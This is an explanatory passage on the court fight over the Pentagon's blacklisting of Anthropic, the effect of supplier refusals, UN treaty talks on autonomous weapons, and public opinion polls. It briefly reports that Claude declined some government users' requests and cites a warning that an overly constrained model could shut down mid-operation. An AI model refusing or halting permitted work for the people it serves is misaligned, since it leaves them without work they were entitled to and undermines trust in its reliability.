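The wording of the laws accounts for part of the difference. Both deal with sabotage, but the 2018 act does not require an adversary. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that a law about saboteurs did not fit a supplier that openly insisted on contract restrictions, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). She also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the government's lawyers had already retreated from much of that order, telling her that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

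The judges also saw the technology differently. Lin found that once the Pentagon had Claude, Anthropic could neither enforce its two restrictions nor see how the Pentagon was using it. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and that Claude had more than once declined requests from government users, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. These findings are compatible, because a model may refuse an instruction as a result of its training even if the company that delivered it has no way to switch it off.

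Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and was reluctant to overrule the Pentagon on security. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the blacklisting because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

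Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed with the majority over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition for a rehearing, saying the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

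Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported it, arguing that the designation was retaliation and that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). A win for Anthropic would remove the designation but would not make the Pentagon accept the company's terms. Neither court suggested that the Pentagon had to keep buying from a supplier whose conditions it disliked.

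### What the refusal changed

On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether by 5 October. That was about a month after the 180-day deadline the Pentagon had set in an order of 6 March.

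The Pentagon reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reports that Claude summarised documents and helped plan logistics. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat.

It is harder to say whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he was unlikely to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Much of that gap probably arose because the government systems did not let the official build AI agents or connect the software to email.

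Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Some of the lost customers were companies that wanted to keep their own Pentagon contracts. One investor said that ten defence start-ups in his portfolio were replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Even so, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

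OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting of Anthropic, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. After heavy criticism from inside and outside the company, OpenAI added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. The public dispute over Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have led to limits that Anthropic could not get by negotiating.

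A defence bill in Congress in July contained a clause forbidding the government to label a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause would make refusing less risky for the next company, but it would not limit what the Pentagon could do with another company's AI.

No evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal kept AI out of any weapon. In April the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any comparable model, in autonomous weapons, so there may have been no such use for the refusal to stop. The dispute may also have made future refusals less effective, because Michael now calls relying on one model a mistake and wants several. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes a surge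 of military interest in smaller firms such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees.

### When a refusal could bind

A supplier has the most power over a customer that has no alternative. Ukraine's interceptor crews had almost no alternative when Starshield's speed restrictions disrupted their missions. The Pentagon, by contrast, had three other large AI companies under contract before its dispute with Anthropic began.

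Each additional supplier makes it less likely that refusals will stop a customer from getting what it wants. Suppose each company has a 50 per cent chance (an invented figure) of refusing a particular use and decides independently. A single supplier would refuse half the time, four would all refuse about 6 per cent of the time, and ten would all refuse about once in a thousand times.

A military can easily replace a company that refuses weapons work only if other suppliers offer close substitutes. A company whose model was far ahead of the others could demand more, but only while its lead lasted, and Michael remarked that the leader changes every month or even every week. For target selection, a lead in large models may give a company little bargaining power, because many companies can write software that runs on the cheap computers already in Russian and Ukrainian drones. Anthropic had more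 bargaining power over target advice, where large models are useful for sorting intelligence, but it had already agreed to supply that.

Companies would be harder to replace if they refused together. If Google and OpenAI had also held out in February, the Pentagon would have had to rely on xAI and much smaller firms. Some Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But each company stood to gain the contracts that another gave up, and competitors who agree not to supply a customer may break antitrust law. The US government can also use a 1950 law to require companies to put defence orders first, though it is uncertain whether that law could force a company to remove restrictions from an AI model.

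Staff are probably the best means companies have of coordinating a refusal, because engineers can move between companies and take their objections with them. Staff pressure changed Google's policy in 2018, but it did not stop Google from dropping its pledge against weapons work in 2025, or Google and OpenAI from accepting the Pentagon's terms a year later.

A maker has even less control over something it has already sold or published. DJI, the Chinese company that makes Mavic drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat. Both armies kept buying the drones through other channels. An AI model is even easier to obtain once its developer releases the weights, because anyone can download and run it without asking. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to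 the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on one of them. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Within days of the report, Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

Joseph Redmon, an American computer scientist, went further than any of these companies. He created YOLO, a fast, free program for recognising objects in video, the basic task of a drone that searches for vehicles. In February 2020 he said he had given up computer vision research because of its military uses and effects on privacy. Other researchers released the next version of YOLO two months later.

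## Treaty talks and public opinion on autonomous weapons

When a researcher or a company gives up weapons work, others can take it over. A treaty would bind every government that joined, and campaigners want one before autonomous weapons become common. Members of the CCW discussed the idea in Geneva from 2014 to 2026 without agreeing on any binding rules.

### Thirteen years of talks

The talks began informally, and a group of government experts took them over in 2017. In 2018 the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a treaty, according to *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018). In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, which created no new obligations. They include that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

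The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that states at the December 2021 conference could not agree to start negotiations. The experts' report of July 2022 contained no limits on the weapons, although every proposal that states had submitted that year, except Russia's, combined prohibitions with regulations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

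In 2023 the CCW's members told its group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, 2026, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*). But the United States and Russia still objected, and diplomats doubted that the talks would lead to international rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

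### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most governments in the talks now favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, points out that many treaties already combine bans and restrictions. The regulations would probably limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over how large an area it may search, and how many weapons an army may use at once. They could also require training for operators.

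Governments disagree about what belongs in the first tier. India wants to define the weapons first, arguing that states otherwise cannot know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine reply that autonomy is a capability armies can add to existing weapons, so a fixed definition would soon be out of date. Bruun thinks a ban could be written without a definition. Negotiators have banned functions, effects and particular uses, as well as weapons that fit a physical description. For autonomous weapons, she suggests looking at functions that prevent people from having the control they need over targeting.

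Such a ban depends on what counts as control. Suppose an officer sends ten drones to search 20 square kilometres for an hour and attack any tank they find. She has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but she never sees the tanks. Some governments would call this adequate control, especially if no civilians live there, and others would say the drones made the decision. Neither the Red Cross's phrase, "meaningful human control", nor the "appropriate" human judgement in the Pentagon's directive settles the officer's case.

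Numerical limits would be clearer, but they would affect some uses far more than others. In the Iran campaign, where the United States struck 340 targets a day, a rule that an officer must examine each target for ten minutes would have required about 57 working hours a day, which seven extra officers could have covered. The same rule would make it impossible to intercept a wave of incoming drones, so negotiators would have to exempt air defence, and armies would then have reason to describe other weapons as defensive.

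States could also agree on a ban so narrow that it forbids almost nothing. In a 2018 position paper, China described the weapons it was concerned about as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves in unexpected ways. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that its operators could recall would fall outside the definition, even if it chose its own targets.

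### The conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious proposal before the review conference of 16–20 November. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028.

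On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The resolution mentioned only "an instrument", so a government could vote for it without wanting a binding treaty. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a smaller count of 98. The legal news site Jurist describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim than the headline.

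Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol, but the wording grew weaker over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific and fits the outcome others reported.

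| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
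| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. By two in the morning the other governments had given up the promise of a binding result, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The conference ended just before five.

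Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed its proposal to take five years to settle a mandate. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

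China, Iran, Ukraine and many European and NATO countries said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Yet Bot Mutiny also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among countries that resisted being bound and advocated a non-binding agreement. Some of them may have been willing to negotiate a protocol while hoping for something weaker.

These positions are weak evidence of what the same governments would ratify. Everyone expected Russia to object, so a government could support a protocol in Geneva without much risk of having to obey one. Ukraine's support is the most surprising, since it has tested autonomous drones and tried to suspend its obligations under the mine treaty. China's support may mean little if it still uses its 2018 definition of autonomous weapons.

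The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until they have finished drafting. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". It is a small step, which allows the experts to write an instrument rather than only elements of one. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. ABC News quotes his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the glass "half full or half empty".

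### How consensus works as a veto

Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. Even if each had only a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and decided independently of the others, the chance that none would object is about 28 per cent (0.99^128). A binding protocol would have to avoid objections more than once, when the experts agree on a text and again when a later meeting adopts it. The CCW last adopted a new protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

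The consensus rule has a purpose, since a protocol is more likely to change what the main military powers do if they have accepted it. The ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule. But Bruun observes that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons that states had shown no military interest in. Several of the states with a veto are already interested in autonomous weapons, and Brazil's delegate told the conference that they were "already in use and being further developed".

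Supporters of a treaty could move the talks out of the CCW, as the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions did. Amnesty International UK reported in 2021 that campaigners were already considering a separate process. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* mentions regional groups and the General Assembly as alternative forums. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, as it did when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. Docherty thinks states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months.

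A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel, and perhaps without Turkey and South Korea. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has had more effect, mainly by getting its members to destroy their stocks. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty would have fewer stocks to destroy, because they could give up target-selection software and keep the drones.

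A treaty without the main users of autonomous weapons could still stop companies in member states from exporting software that lets drones choose targets, and stop soldiers from those states from helping allies use it. It would also give negotiators an agreed definition to work from if the main users changed their minds. These gains would do little in the next decade to restrain the armies most likely to let drones choose targets.

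### Promises about human control

The United States and China made a narrower promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the promise in their published accounts of the meeting, but it is not a treaty and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 had already promised to keep a human in the loop.

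Leaders can easily promise that humans will make decisions about using nuclear weapons, because they give up almost nothing by doing so. No president wants a program to start a nuclear war on his behalf. The promise also leaves governments free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise on a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide may simply trust the advice. Even so, the promise has not become a general rule. Many participants in UN talks on military AI in 2026 insisted that humans must make these decisions, but the talks reached no consensus on what to do about military AI, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

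Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same week as the Geneva conference. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go much further than the nuclear promise, but Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that the agreement appeared in no statement released after the talks. China's published account has only a general sentence that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

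Bessent's wording would also permit nearly everything either army now does. An officer who approves a list of targets is involved in the decision, and so is one who launches a swarm and lets it search. The United States told delegates in Geneva that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but still refused to commit to a binding treaty.

Both countries had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI earlier in the year. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that their refusal made other countries hesitate, and quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", like the one in the first version of the worked example. But because the declaration was voluntary, fear of being bound by law can't fully explain why the two governments didn't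 sign it.

### What polls and experiments have found

Most people polled oppose autonomous weapons. The largest survey with published results for many countries is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. On average, 61 per cent opposed using the weapons, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion. Human Rights Watch (2021), which commissioned the poll for the campaign against the weapons, reported that two-thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent said they might malfunction.

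A similar poll in 2018 also found 61 per cent opposed, up from 56 per cent in 2017. Part of the rise, which campaigners took as growing opposition, may come from the change of countries, since the 2018 poll covered 26 countries and the earlier one 23. Amnesty International USA gives the 2018 figures for some of the main military powers: 60 per cent opposed in China, 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. A national sample of about 1,000 has a margin of error of three points, so the American figure is barely distinguishable from half.

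More people support a treaty than oppose the weapons. In October 2026 a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents wanted one to control the use of AI weapons. That question is easy to agree with, since it mentions no drawbacks and "control" could mean only slight restrictions.

The University of Maryland polled Americans after showing them arguments for and against a ban on autonomous weapons, including the warning that a country that renounced them could give its enemies an advantage. Seventy-four per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning their development, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

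In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz had found that opposition to the weapons themselves was much less firm. Its two survey experiments gave Americans different information before asking for their views. Respondents who heard that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

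The Maryland result is consistent with this, because a treaty with an enforcement agency would restrain rivals too, while Horowitz asked what the United States should do when rivals were not restrained. People can prefer a world without the weapons and still want their own army to have them if others do. No such treaty exists, so Horowitz's question is closer to the one governments now face.

A more recent experiment, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024), tested the reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons. Americans' attitudes depended strongly on whether they believed these weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Many people who tell pollsters that machines should never kill may therefore accept the weapons once they seem accurate. If so,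 public opposition will weaken as the software improves, as will the armies' own caution.

### How opinion could bind a government

A government can ignore public opinion when doing so has no consequences for it. The 59 per cent of Russians who opposed autonomous weapons in 2018 had no safe way to vote out the government or organise against its drones, and much the same is true in China. In a democracy, public opinion usually affects weapons policy through a smaller group that has power over a decision. A coalition partner delayed Germany's armed drones, and Google's engineers ended the company's first contract for Project Maven. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in 2018 asking for a ban, and Belgium later helped to lead the group of seven.

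Public opinion could also matter legally, through the Martens clause. Treaties on the laws of war have included this clause since 1899, and it says that people remain under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners cite polls as evidence of that conscience. Horowitz designed his experiments partly to test this argument, and the opinions he measured changed so much with circumstances that they are weak evidence of a settled conscience. A court is also unlikely to outlaw a weapon on this ground alone. The International Court of Justice discussed the clause in 1996 but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance.

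Strong public opposition to autonomous weapons does not reliably produce government support for a treaty. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) found the strongest opposition in Turkey, at 78 per cent, followed by South Korea and Hungary at 74 per cent. Turkey and South Korea both resisted a binding law in 2026. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy across its border, and Turkey sells armed drones to much of the world. None of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty expects a neighbour to invade.

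Support for the weapons was highest in India, at 50 per cent, and Israel, at 41 per cent. Israel voted against the UN resolution in October, but its government would very likely have done so whatever the public thought, given its wars and its arms industry.

Voters also have to care enough about the weapons to punish a government for using them. Few elections are decided by how a drone finds its target, and most voters would never learn whether a person or a program had chosen the target. A well-documented massacre by an autonomous weapon could change that, particularly in a country fighting far from home. The government of a country under attack could answer that the same drones were keeping its soldiers alive, the argument that most swayed Horowitz's respondents.
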